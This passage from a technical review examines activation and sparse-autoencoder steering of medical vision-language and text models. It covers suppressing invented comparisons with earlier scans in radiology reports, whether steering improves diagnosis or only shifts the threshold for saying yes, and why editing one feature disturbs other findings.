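The gap widens with more classes. With four classes built the same way, the cosine is 0.81 for QR and 0.89 for the plain average; with ten, it is 0.76 and 0.95. Averaging cancels content that varies between classes, as Li and colleagues argue, but it does so without QR. QR does stop two nearly identical classes from counting twice, but it replaces the second with the small part that differs from the first, scaled up to full length, and that part may be mostly noise.

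The signs of the QR columns also matter. They are arbitrary, like those of principal components, and Li and colleagues don't say how they chose them. If q₁ in the example pointed the other way, the cosine with the style would drop from 0.79 to −0.21.

In real reports, clinical findings are probably not spread evenly across the classes. In Bannur and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, 67% of the pneumonia cases were worsening and 8% were improving, while 55% of the pneumothoraces were stable. A "worsened" direction could therefore include a substantial pneumonia component.

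The text pairs also differ in more than their references to earlier scans. In an example from Ramesh and colleagues, their software shortened "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged" to "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours", which removes the finding along with the comparison. A correct edit would state what the contours look like now. About a third of the keywords also remained after cleaning. A direction built from such pairs may partly push the model to write less, which would fit the short steered reports.

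### What the comparisons between directions show

The full recipe beat two simpler directions on BiomedGPT, one based on the average difference over all pairs and the other on 50 hand-picked pairs that differed by a single word. At the attention outputs, the full recipe lowered the FilBERT score to 0.1889, while the 50-pair direction lowered it to 0.2154. The all-pairs direction hardly lowered the score (0.2354 at best) and reduced macro-F1 to 0.1720, but Li and colleagues list no result for it at the attention outputs, where the full recipe did best.

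This suggests that the whole recipe is useful, but not that QR is the reason. The recipe also sorts the findings into classes and gives each class equal weight, and either step could explain the advantage. Averaging the same class directions without QR would isolate QR's effect, but Li and colleagues don't report that test.

Li and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to removing clinical content. They took hidden states from reports without history, found the main directions in which these states vary, and removed those directions from the overall direction. The resulting direction suppressed comparisons less than the original. They conclude that comparison language and writing style are entangled in the model. Reports without history vary in their findings as well as their style, so comparison language may also be entangled with clinical content.

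The study's controls, which the MAIRA-2 and RadVLM experiments lacked, are a strength. Random directions, shuffled versions of the steering direction and directions at right angles to it did not suppress comparisons, so the effect depends on the particular direction and isn't just a result of disturbing the model. The question about label accuracy remains open because Li and colleagues don't report macro-F1 for the controls. Farina and colleagues found that random directions can raise F1 too, at least when a model answers yes-or-no questions about pneumonia.

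### Models where it did not work

On a smaller model with a two-layer decoder, the full recipe raised the FilBERT score from 0.2703 to at least 0.2887. The 50-pair direction lowered it to 0.2220 but raised the cue-word share. Li and colleagues think the small model's hidden states are too simple for the more refined direction. Their sentence counts for this model on CheXpert Plus look better, falling from 1.80 to 1.27 per report. They list this as a 40.9% reduction, but it works out to 29%.

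Steering had almost no effect on LLaVA-Med. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's design. LLaVA-Med receives the image as a series of tokens before the text, while BiomedGPT uses the image again as it generates the report. They suggest that LLaVA-Med's design spreads the tendency to compare with earlier scans too widely for a single direction to capture.

A simpler explanation is that LLaVA-Med's unsteered reports contained nothing for steering to remove, since they had a cue-word share of 0.0000 and a FilBERT score of 0.0505. MAIRA-2 also receives the image as tokens before the text, and steering its comparison feature removed the comparisons from at least one report. A fair test of this design would need a model that uses it and often invents comparisons.

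All of these results concern impressions, not the longer findings sections that most report-writing models produce. A model that dropped "heart size is stable" from a findings section would have to describe heart size from the image instead, and nobody has tested whether it can do so with this method.

### When the steering has to be off

If the model does receive an earlier scan, "unchanged" may be one of the most useful words in the report. In the MIMIC-CXR test set that Bannur and colleagues used for MAIRA-2, 88.6% of studies had an earlier scan, and radiologists mentioned a comparison in 91.8% of those. In a hospital with similar patients and a model that can use earlier scans, the steering would be switched off for most studies. Leaving it on would defeat the purpose of a system like *TIM* (2026), which is designed to describe how disease changes between two exams.

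Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so setting λ to zero restores the original model exactly. Li and colleagues see this as steering's main advantage over retraining on cleaned reports. It would have the same advantage over the preference training in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024).

The switch should depend on which images the model has received, not on what the text mentions. *CCD* (2025) gives an example from MIMIC-CXR in which the clinical notes refer to earlier X-rays and a lateral view, although the model has only one frontal image. A switch that searched the notes for mentions of earlier exams would turn steering off for this report, even though the report needs it.

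Such text strongly influenced MAIRA-2, which mentioned comparisons in 85.6% of reports when given both the earlier image and report and the comparison section. When Bannur and colleagues removed the earlier image and report but kept the comparison section, the figure was 72.9%. It fell to 38.6% only when they removed the comparison section as well. Deleting that section whenever there is no earlier scan would be a simple first step, and steering could then target the comparisons the model still makes.

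## Does steering improve diagnosis, or only shift the threshold for saying yes?

Steering mostly shifts the threshold, judging by the one study of chest X-ray models that tested for the difference. Farina and colleagues steered three models towards pneumonia and saw large gains on a standard score. In two of them, no reliable gain remained once each version of the model had its own threshold. The third kept its gain, but it may not have become better at recognising pneumonia.

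In written reports too, steering may only lower the threshold for reporting a finding. After steering, RadVLM missed fewer findings and reported more false ones, which is what a lower threshold would produce.

### How a shift can look like better diagnosis

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who get a "yes" from a test, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who get a "no". A model produces a score for each patient, and the decision threshold is the score above which the answer counts as yes. Lowering the threshold tends to raise sensitivity and reduce specificity.

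Suppose steering adds 0.18 to every patient's score:

| Patients | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.63, 0.58, 0.53 |
| Normal | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.48, 0.38, 0.28 |

With a threshold of 0.5, steering raises F1 from 0 to 1. But it doesn't change the order of the patients, and lowering the threshold to 0.32 without steering would have given the same result.

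A shift like this is the first thing to expect from adding a fixed vector. If the layers after the edit only computed a weighted sum of the hidden state, the new score would be

w · (h + αd) = w · h + α(w · d)

The last term is the same for every patient, so steering could not change the order of their scores. Real layers are not linear, so steering can change the order, for better or worse. AUROC reflects such changes but is unaffected by pure shifts, because it depends only on how often an ill patient scores higher than a healthy one.

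### Three models and one question

Farina and colleagues used 624 chest X-rays of children, 390 labelled as pneumonia and 234 as normal. They asked each model whether the patient had pneumonia and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the answer. They steered with the pneumonia directions from text and from images, and with the "yes" direction. As further controls, they used reversed vectors and 20 random vectors of the same length, but they give no results for the reversed vectors.

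At a threshold of 0.5, the text direction raised MedGemma's F1 from 0.576 to 0.868, and the image direction raised it to 0.859. The "yes" direction, which contained nothing about pneumonia, raised it the most, to 0.873. An F1 of 0.576 is consistent with a model that finds about 40% of the pneumonia cases with almost no false alarms, and almost any push towards "yes" would raise such a model's F1.

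For each model, with and without steering, the researchers then chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on 100 separate images and applied it to the test set.

| F1 after calibration | Unsteered | Text direction | Image direction | "Yes" direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.899 | 0.887 |
| CheXOne | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.852 | 0.807 |
| NV-Reason | 0.769 | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.798 |

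MedGemma did better without steering at a new threshold than with any of the steering directions at 0.5. CheXOne's small gain with the text direction could easily be due to chance (95% interval from −0.046 to 0.063).

The random vectors also changed F1 a great deal at the 0.5 threshold. In CheXOne, all three chosen directions fell within or near the range of the random vectors. MedGemma's text direction did clearly better than random vectors but gave no gain after calibration. So a direction that beats random vectors has an effect specific to it, but that effect may still be only a shift in the threshold for saying yes.

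The way Farina and colleagues chose their steering settings may have favoured threshold shifts. They picked the layer and strength with the highest F1, presumably measured at a threshold of 0.5, before they calibrated any thresholds. This method favours settings that push scores across 0.5. Choosing by AUROC would have given steering a better chance to improve how patients are ranked.

Researchers have found the same problem in general image models. Contrastive decoding runs a model a second time on a degraded input, such as a noisy image, and uses the difference between the two outputs to adjust the answer. Yin, Si and Wang tested it in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) on questions about whether an object was in a picture. The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions. On one set, the unmodified model answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. One contrastive method raised this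 to 46.4% and increased accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the model already answered "yes" too often, at 54.0%. The same method raised this to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Telling the model to answer "yes" if possible produced gains similar to those of contrastive decoding.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, replaced the contrastive adjustment with a single constant added to the "yes" score on all 9,000 questions. The best constant, which contains no information about any image, raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of three contrastive methods did. They appear to have chosen that constant using the same questions, which would slightly inflate its accuracy.

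### The gain that survived calibration

NV-Reason's unsteered score of 0.769 is suspiciously easy to reproduce. Answering "yes" for all 624 children would give 390 correct answers and 234 false alarms:

F1 = 2 × 390 / (2 × 390 + 234) = 0.769

The two figures agree to four decimal places. The calibrated threshold was apparently so low that nearly every child counted as ill, so the steered model was compared only with a rule that ignores the X-ray. Steering with the image direction beat that rule. The model correctly classified 137 of the 234 healthy children as healthy and missed 13 of the 390 ill ones.

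It is less clear whether steering helped the model rank the children, because Farina and colleagues don't report the unsteered model's AUROC. For the steered versions they give PR-AUC, another measure of ranking, on which a random order would score about 0.625 here. The text direction scored 0.916, the "yes" direction 0.886 and the image direction 0.864. By this measure the "yes" direction ranked the children at least as well as the image direction. Its F1 was much lower, probably because its threshold was poor, giving a sensitivity of 99.5% and a specificity of only 16.7%. The unsteered model may also have had a poor threshold, and a better one would then have removed some of the apparent gain from steering.

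NV-Reason also rarely begins its answer with "Yes" or "No", probably because its developers trained it to write out its reasoning. The test therefore compared two words that the unsteered model was very unlikely to write. Steering raised their combined probability to 5% with the text direction and 25% with the image direction. With the "yes" direction, it was 0.02%. Farina and colleagues think steering helped both by returning the model to the expected answer format and by separating ill from healthy children somewhat better. They add that a different prompt or a few worked examples might have helped the unsteered model too. A fairer baseline would be to let the unsteered model finish its reasoning and then read its answer.

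The comparison with random vectors doesn't settle the question, because the researchers made it only at the 0.5 threshold. Steering with a random vector and then calibrating might have helped NV-Reason as well.

Even if the gain is real, F1 overstates how useful it would be in most clinics, because 62.5% of the test children had pneumonia. If only 50 of 1,000 children had it, a model with the image direction's sensitivity and specificity would detect 48 of them and wrongly flag about 394 others.

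### From one word to a written answer

A report-writing model has no threshold that a hospital can set for reporting a finding. Wherever it could mention an effusion, it chooses among competing words, and steering it towards "effusion" makes it mention one on weaker evidence. Steering could therefore substitute for the missing threshold. A hospital that worried most about missed findings could increase the steering strength and accept more false findings.

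Steering improves diagnosis if the model misses fewer findings at the same rate of false findings. Researchers could test this by steering at several strengths, plotting the rate of missed findings against the rate of false ones, and comparing the curve with that of a simpler method, such as adding a constant to the model's scores for disease names. The RadVLM experiment included no such comparison, so steering may only have made the model more likely to report findings.

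The pneumonia test is a poor guide to reports in other respects. It doesn't measure location, severity or how one sentence influences the next. Its result may also depend on how the question is worded. According to *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording a question without changing its meaning can change both MedGemma's answer and the gap between its "yes" and "no" scores.

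Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested steering on free text, but without images. A Qwen model responded to 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an emergency. A keyword program checked whether the model recognised each hazard, and the unsteered model recognised 65. The researchers built a direction from the difference between the 65 cases where the model recognised the hazard and the 79 where it missed it.

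| Direction and strength | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Recognised hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard direction, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction, 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Hazard direction, 10 | 19 | 4 |

The table can't show whether steering improved diagnosis, because both columns count only patients with a hazard. A direction that made the model raise the alarm for everyone would score perfectly. The unsteered model raised it in 40 of the 256 harmless cases, and the main text doesn't report the figure for the steered model. The random result at strength 5 does suggest that the apparent improvement in the last row isn't just the effect of disturbing the model. However, some corrections may be changes of wording. When Basu and colleagues refined the keyword program, the unsteered model's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73% with no change to its responses.

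They had expected more from steering because a simple classifier could use the hidden states to tell hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They conclude that the model encodes far more information than it uses in its responses. The high AUROC may be partly due to how they assembled the cases. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source of the text would reach about 0.83.

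The gains from steering largely disappear on multiple-choice questions, which have no "yes" threshold to shift. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested 29 steering configurations on 1,273 medical exam questions, using directions that separate a model's correct answers from its mistakes. None reliably improved accuracy. In three conditions that Liu examined closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers. The answers also drifted towards a single option, much as the "yes" direction pushes every patient towards the same answer. The tests could have missed a small benefit, since the estimated change in accuracy for one of the main methods was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4.

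In written answers, the effect of the rule for choosing each word could also be mistaken for an effect of steering. Contrastive decoding usually includes a filter that removes unlikely words, which brings the output closer to always taking the most likely word. Bendre and colleagues found that this filter produced most of contrastive decoding's apparent benefit in image captions. Always taking the most likely word, with no contrastive step, produced the fewest invented objects in all three models they tested. Steered and unsteered reports should therefore use the same rule for choosing words.

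### Steering towards a known diagnosis

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, report a small gain in correct diagnoses from steering text models. They used 8,617 discharge notes, which summarise a patient's hospital stay. Hospital coders had given each note diagnosis codes, and the researchers used the main code to sort the notes into 17 broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory or digestive system. They then built a direction for each chapter from SAE feature values:

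v = W_dec [mean(z in the chapter) − mean(z outside it)]

Each direction combines many features, unlike the single features used to steer MAIRA-2.

In the first test, eleven models had to choose the letter of the correct chapter. The researchers picked the best layer and strength on half of the notes and measured the effect on the other half. Steering raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.041 to 0.078 in the five Qwen-family models, but by only 0.001 to 0.019 in the six Gemma-family models. The interval included zero for two of the Gemma models. The largest rise was in II-Medical-8B, which gave the same letter for about 98% of notes without steering. Like NV-Reason, it had trouble with the answer format, so part of its gain may come from better formatting.

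As controls, the researchers shuffled the chapter labels before building a direction, steered towards the wrong chapter, used random vectors, and pushed directly towards the correct answer letter.

For the pretrained 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues list a chapter-specific effect of 0.033, which is the difference between steering with the chapter direction and steering with random vectors. Nearly all of this difference arises because the random vectors lowered the probability by 0.032, while the chapter direction raised it by only 0.0015. In the instruction-tuned version of the same size the difference was zero, and in MedGemma-4B the random vectors did slightly better than the chapter direction.

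The letter control serves the same purpose as the "yes" direction in the pneumonia study. The letter control did not reproduce the effect, which is evidence against a simple answer bias. However, the researchers took the letter's direction from the model's final output step and added it at an earlier layer, where the model may represent a preference for that letter quite differently. A direction built by contrasting prompts with different answer letters would be a stricter control.

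The published prompt also contains an error. In ICD-9, the coding system the researchers used, codes 390 to 459 are circulatory diseases, but the prompt labels them "Sense Organs", and every later chapter name is one range off. A heart attack has the code 410, so one answer letter has the correct code range and the next has the correct chapter name. If the experiments used this prompt, the models had to resolve that conflict as well as identify the disease.

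The researchers chose each note's direction from its correct chapter, which is a bigger problem for any claim about diagnosis. This reasonably tests whether a direction influences the model, but it gives away the answer. They argue that a hospital system would know which department it serves, but a department is only a rough guide to the correct chapter, since a patient on a heart ward may have pneumonia.

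The test on written diagnoses used the same advantage. Three models wrote a diagnosis for each of 1,624 notes, with steering active at every word:

| Model | Net gain per 100 notes | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 | 46 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.3 | 87 | 49 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.2 | 69 | 49 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the net gains and the number of answers that changed, and the last two columns are calculated from these. The Gemma result could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Steering along random directions did not help, and steering along directions for the wrong chapter made the answers worse. Even with the correct chapter supplied, steering turned dozens of each model's right answers into wrong ones. More would be lost if the department indicated the wrong chapter.

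A "correct diagnosis" means only that the text named the right chapter out of 17. The notes included the section that states the discharge diagnosis, at least in the letter test. If the written test used the same notes, the models were partly copying or classifying a diagnosis a doctor had already made.

The researchers also counted how many answers changed. A strength that worked in Qwen3-8B changed only 13 of 1,624 answers in Gemma-3-4B, against 12 for a random direction, because Gemma's hidden states are much larger. When they scaled the strength to the usual difference between chapters in each model, 118 answers changed. Without the count, the first result would have looked like evidence that the direction didn't work. Basu and colleagues' edit to SAE features may also have been too weak, since it changed none of the 144 hazard results.

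### Why the SAE directions beat raw ones

In earlier work on general models, the raw difference between average hidden states steered better than SAE features. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the opposite. In Qwen3-8B, at the best strength, the SAE direction raised the correct letter's probability by 0.038 and the raw direction raised it by 0.003. In a larger Qwen model, the raw direction hurt at every strength they tried, while the SAE direction helped slightly at the lowest strength.

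The two directions are closely related. Each hidden state equals its SAE reconstruction plus an error, so

raw direction = SAE direction + average difference in SAE error

The SAE direction leaves out whatever the SAE could not reconstruct. The researchers think this removes components that correlate with a chapter but do not affect the model's later computation.

For example, suppose the raw difference is (3, 4), and the SAE captures only the first number. At a steering strength of 10, the SAE direction adds (10, 0) and the raw direction adds (6, 8). If later layers use only the first number to identify the disease, the raw direction raises that number by 6 instead of 10 and adds a large disturbance of 8 to the second.

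This explanation fits the results, but the researchers could test it by steering with the error part alone, which should help little if the explanation is right. They also compared the two directions at only one layer per model. If they chose that layer to suit the SAE direction, the raw direction might do better at another layer.

### What the clinicians judged

The study's blinded test with clinicians did not involve steering. Qwen3.5-27B answered 38 orthopaedic questions three times, once with no assigned role, once as a specialist in the right field, and once as a specialist in the wrong field. A senior resident surgeon and a medical student compared the answers in pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had predicted that the raters would prefer the answer in each pair during which the musculoskeletal direction was more active.

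Leaving out ties, the prediction was right in 55.7% of 194 judgments, close to chance. Among the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activity, it was right 76% of the time. These percentages may be less certain than 194 judgments would normally make them, because the judgments come from only 38 questions and both raters saw the same answers. The activity might help to choose between two answers, but raising it by steering wouldn't necessarily make an answer better.

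The test does show how misleading accuracy on a closed question can be. Telling a model to act as the right specialist raised its accuracy on the chapter letters by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points, but the clinicians preferred answers written without a role by 41 to 23. One answer written in the specialist role included blood pressure and temperature readings that nobody had supplied.

### Controls for a claim of clinical improvement

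A claim that steering improves diagnosis needs at least these controls:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A separate threshold for the steered and unsteered model, with AUROC for both | A shift in the threshold |
| A direction towards "yes", or towards the answer letter | A change in answering habits |
| Random vectors at the same layer and length, calibrated in the same way | An effect of any disturbance |
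| A direction chosen without knowing the diagnosis | A hint that gives away the answer |
| Counts of right answers lost and of healthy patients newly flagged | Harm hidden by an average |

Farina and colleagues come closest to running both controls. They used the same directions for every patient and calibrated the thresholds, but they did not report the unsteered AUROC or calibrate the random vectors. For a report-writing model, the first control would compare how many findings the steered and unsteered models miss when both report false findings at the same rate. The second could use a direction that makes the model list more findings of any kind. If that direction recovered as many missed effusions as the effusion feature, with no more false findings, the effusion feature would have no advantage over it.

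## Why does changing one feature disturb other findings?

Researchers don't know for certain why changing one feature disturbs other findings. Bouzid and colleagues found that their edits to MAIRA-2 changed unrelated content more often than the intended finding, and they call the reasons speculative. At least five causes are plausible, and several may act at once. Most of the evidence for them comes from general models and may not apply to X-ray reports.

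| Possible cause | Evidence from clinical models | Evidence from general models |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that occur together have overlapping directions | An effusion edit also added atelectasis | In GPT-2, features with close neighbours disturb more features |
| The SAE divides concepts badly | Near-duplicate labels in MAIRA-2 | A mathematical proof and retraining experiments |
| The label describes what activates a feature, not what the feature does | In text models, steering works at only some of the layers where a disease is easy to detect | Many features respond to a concept but don't produce it |
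| The edit reaches words it should leave alone | No test that isolates this cause | Selective edits do less damage |
| The push is too strong | Reports lose coherence | Text becomes repetitive and accuracy collapses |

### Findings that occur together

Suppose later layers detect a finding by taking the dot product of the hidden state with that finding's direction. Let the directions be

e = (1, 0) for effusion

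a = (0.6, 0.8) for atelectasis

The effusion direction, e, and the atelectasis direction both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. A push of 10 along e therefore raises the effusion reading by 10 and the atelectasis reading by 10 × 0.6 = 6. Two random directions in MAIRA-2's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the same push would change an unrelated reading by only about 0.16. Chance overlap is therefore unlikely to add a particular finding to the report, although thousands of small shifts could add up.

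The overlap may also come from the way researchers compute the direction. Suppose the model keeps effusion and atelectasis at right angles, but 60% of patients with an effusion have atelectasis, compared with 20% of the others. The difference between the two groups' average hidden states is then

d = e + (0.6 − 0.2)a = e + 0.4a

Steering along d adds some atelectasis with every effusion. Choosing patients so that atelectasis is equally common in both groups would prevent this. An SAE trained on ordinary reports has a similar problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of sentiment and topic in *Position*. If the two always change together in the training examples, the learned directions won't represent either one separately.

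Researchers can also subtract the overlap. In the two-vector example, pushing along e − 0.6a = (0.64, −0.48) leaves the atelectasis reading unchanged, but the push must be 12.5 long instead of 10 to have the same effect on effusion. With a cosine of 0.9, it would have to be 23. Li and colleagues similarly removed the main directions of ordinary report content from their comparison direction, and the edit then suppressed comparisons less well.

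Steering might add atelectasis even if the directions didn't overlap. In the MAIRA-2 case described earlier, the sentence about the new effusion came before the sentence that changed from possible infection to possible atelectasis. Each word the model writes depends on the words before it, so the effusion sentence alone may have caused the later change. To check, researchers could turn steering off, insert "There is a small left pleural effusion" into the report and let the model continue.

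### One concept, several features

SAE training rewards using few features, and this can produce misleading ones. In feature absorption, a feature for a narrow concept takes over part of the job of a broader one. Suppose p is the direction for effusion and c, at right angles to it, is the direction for loculation (fluid trapped in pockets). A token about a loculated effusion has the hidden state p + c, which the SAE can reconstruct perfectly in two ways:

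| Features in the SAE | Active on this token | Sum of feature values |
|---|---|---|
| "Effusion" (p) and "loculated" (c) | Both | 2 |
| "Effusion" (p) and "loculated effusion" ((p + c)/√2) | Only the second | 1.41 |

A penalty on feature values favours absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when one concept occurs only where another does, increasing absorption lowers the penalty while reconstruction stays perfect. Top-K SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their limited number of active features for other uses, so the incentive is similar.

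In the example, switching off "effusion" would leave every loculated effusion in the report, because that feature does not activate for them. Boosting "loculated effusion" to describe the fluid more precisely would also strengthen the claim that there is fluid.

MAIRA-2's SAE shows signs of splitting, in which several features share one concept. Among the 61 features with the best labels, Bouzid and colleagues found seven apparent repetitions, including two features for atelectasis and two for a raised half of the diaphragm. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report that 80 of 500 features at layer 16 of RadVLM had opposite effects on false and missing findings. Each of these features may mix several concepts, but a feature that makes the model mention more findings of every kind would also add false findings while reducing missing ones.

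If a concept is split across several features, steering them together may work better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that in general language models, the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. Features whose directions resemble that of a simple classifier for the target behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so adding these neighbours can improve the selection.

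Retraining an SAE can also change which features it contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Top-K SAEs, the kind used on RadVLM, depended more on the starting values than an older design did. A second SAE for RadVLM might therefore contain different features to suppress, with different side effects.

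The instability may matter less than one would expect from the 30% figure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear after retraining. The stable features carried most of the information needed for the model's predictions, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare wordings and had little effect individually. In artificial data, SAEs recovered the same small subspace each time but divided it into different features, just as the same plane can be described with different pairs of axes.

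Directions that combine many features should then be more reproducible than single features, and a result from clinical text models fits this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new SAE on a medical version of a Qwen model and rebuilt their 17 disease-chapter directions. The new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 with those from the original model's SAE.

### What a label leaves out

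A feature's label is evidence only of an association, as Joshi and colleagues point out, and amplifying the feature may do something other than what the label describes. Both scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* start from the 20 vocabulary words that best match the feature's decoder direction.

- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that are among those 20.
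- The output score measures how much amplifying the feature, after the neutral prompt "In my experience,", raises the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 words.

In two Gemma 2 models, few features had both high input scores and high output scores. High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers and high output scores of the last third, while both scores were low in between. The layer steered in MAIRA-2, 15 of 32, is near the middle. If MAIRA-2 follows the same pattern, its SAE may have had few features with high output scores, although a feature could still influence a report without promoting particular words.

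Some features promote the words that usually accompany a concept instead of the concept itself. Amplifying one for "contact" made Gemma write "lenses" over and over. Amplifying one for "primary" produced a mention of a teacher at medium strength and "school school school" at high strength. MAIRA-2's telephone feature may have worked the same way when it added a pneumothorax to the report but no mention of a phone call.

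Keeping only features with high output scores improved steering on AxBench, a test of steering towards many different concepts. Within the same experiment, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (1.2 times). The advertised two- to threefold gain compares the filtered features with another study's lower baseline. Filtering also drops concepts that have no good feature, but a hospital that wants fewer missed pneumothoraces can't switch to a concept that is easier to steer.

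Clinical text models show a similar gap between detecting a concept and controlling it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could detect a note's disease chapter about equally well at almost every layer, but steering Qwen3-8B changed the probability of the correct answer by 0.283 in the most responsive layers and by only 0.022 elsewhere. The responsive layers were 60% to 85% of the way through the Qwen models. In the Gemma models, steering worked best in early layers, but the effects there were small.

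### How a strong push weakens everything else

A strong push can disturb other findings even if no directions overlap. Vicuna, the language model from which MAIRA-2's decoder was built, rescales the hidden state to a standard size before each computation. If steering makes one component much larger, rescaling makes all the others smaller. The average hidden state at MAIRA-2's steered layer has a length of about 22.3. For a push of length α at right angles to it, the original content keeps this share of its strength:

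share = 22.3 / √(22.3² + α²)

| Length of the push | Share that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 25 | 67% |
| 100 | 22% |

Later layers then receive hidden states unlike any from training, and their response is hard to predict. This calculation covers a single token, but Bouzid and colleagues steered at every token, so weaker signals for other findings could affect the whole report.

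Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say that raising the strength beyond the best setting "breaks coherent reporting". However, the strengths they list end at 0.5, where two of their three models did best, so either they tested higher values that they don't list, or the statement applies mainly to RadVLM. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that the benefit rises and then falls with strength in all eleven models. But in seven of them, the best result came at the highest strength tried, so the fall can't have been visible at the layer they chose.

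### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can also push some inputs away from the intended concept. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrast directions on 40 sets of two-option questions, mostly about a model's opinions and personality. They steered Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 chat models at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they subtracted the undesired option's score from the desired option's score and fitted a line to the difference against steering strength. A negative slope means steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

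Every behaviour the researchers examined included questions with negative slopes, and in several sets almost half the questions had them. An average would hide this, because if 60 reports move by +1 and 40 by −1, the mean is still +0.2. Part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though the researchers had balanced these options when they built the directions.

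Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs of unreliable steering in 36 sets of paired examples. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. Braun concludes that a single straight direction approximates some concepts poorly. For instance, an effusion can look quite different when the patient is lying down rather than upright, so one vector may not suit both views.

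Researchers could check for these warning signs before steering a clinical model. Li and colleagues already have 5,000 pairs of hidden states from reports with and without comparisons, and could measure how consistent the differences are from pair to pair. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues steered text models towards the correct chapter, the models lost some answers they had previously got right. This suggests that the problem exists in medicine too, but it doesn't show how often the steering itself pushed the wrong way.

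### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to identify badly behaved features without steering them first. The study took 300 features from the SAEs of each of four general language models and 2,048 Wikipedia passages of 48 tokens. To measure the side effects, Duan added each feature's decoder direction at the last token, at strength 1, in a mix of passages where the feature was active and passages where it wasn't. There were two main measures:

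- Stability is the cosine between the change in the model's word scores in one passage and the average change across passages. A value of 1 means that the edit always has the same kind of effect.
- Spread is the number of features at a later layer that change by more than 0.05. For the final test, Duan divided it by the size of the change in word scores, so that weak features wouldn't look clean merely because they did little.

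The predictions used information available before steering: how close the feature's direction is to its neighbours' (crowding), how often the feature is active, which features are active with it, and how strongly its direction directly affects the vocabulary. A regression fitted to some features predicted the side effects of others. Duan then used new passages to compare features predicted to have few side effects with features predicted to have many, with 25 to 32 features in each group.

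| Model | Correlation of predicted and measured stability | Correlation for spread | Stability, clean and messy | Spread per unit of effect, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.68, 0.71* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.174, 0.214* | 0.433, 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.220, 0.212* | 0.209, 0.281 |

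*The difference could easily be due to chance.

The clean features were better on both measures only in GPT-2, and the difference in spread there is not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Llama, the largest of the four models, the clean features had 26% less spread but were hardly more stable. Their stability averaged only 0.22, so the edit's effect still varied greatly from passage to passage.

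The best single predictor of spread also differed between models. In GPT-2 it was crowding (correlation 0.47), as the overlap explanation would suggest. In Llama and Pythia it was the direct effect on the vocabulary. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that crowding partly predicts how much steering a feature needs to reach a fixed effect, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in magnitude. In Qwen3-8B, though, crowding predicted only whether a feature responded at all. A rule learned from one model may therefore not work for MAIRA-2.

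MAIRA-2 would be a good model for testing the approach, because Microsoft has released its SAEs and Bouzid and colleagues have already measured the off-target rates of 67 features. Comparing those rates with crowding would require no new reports. It would also show whether movement in later features, which is all Duan measured, leads to wrong findings in a finished report.

### Steering only where it is needed

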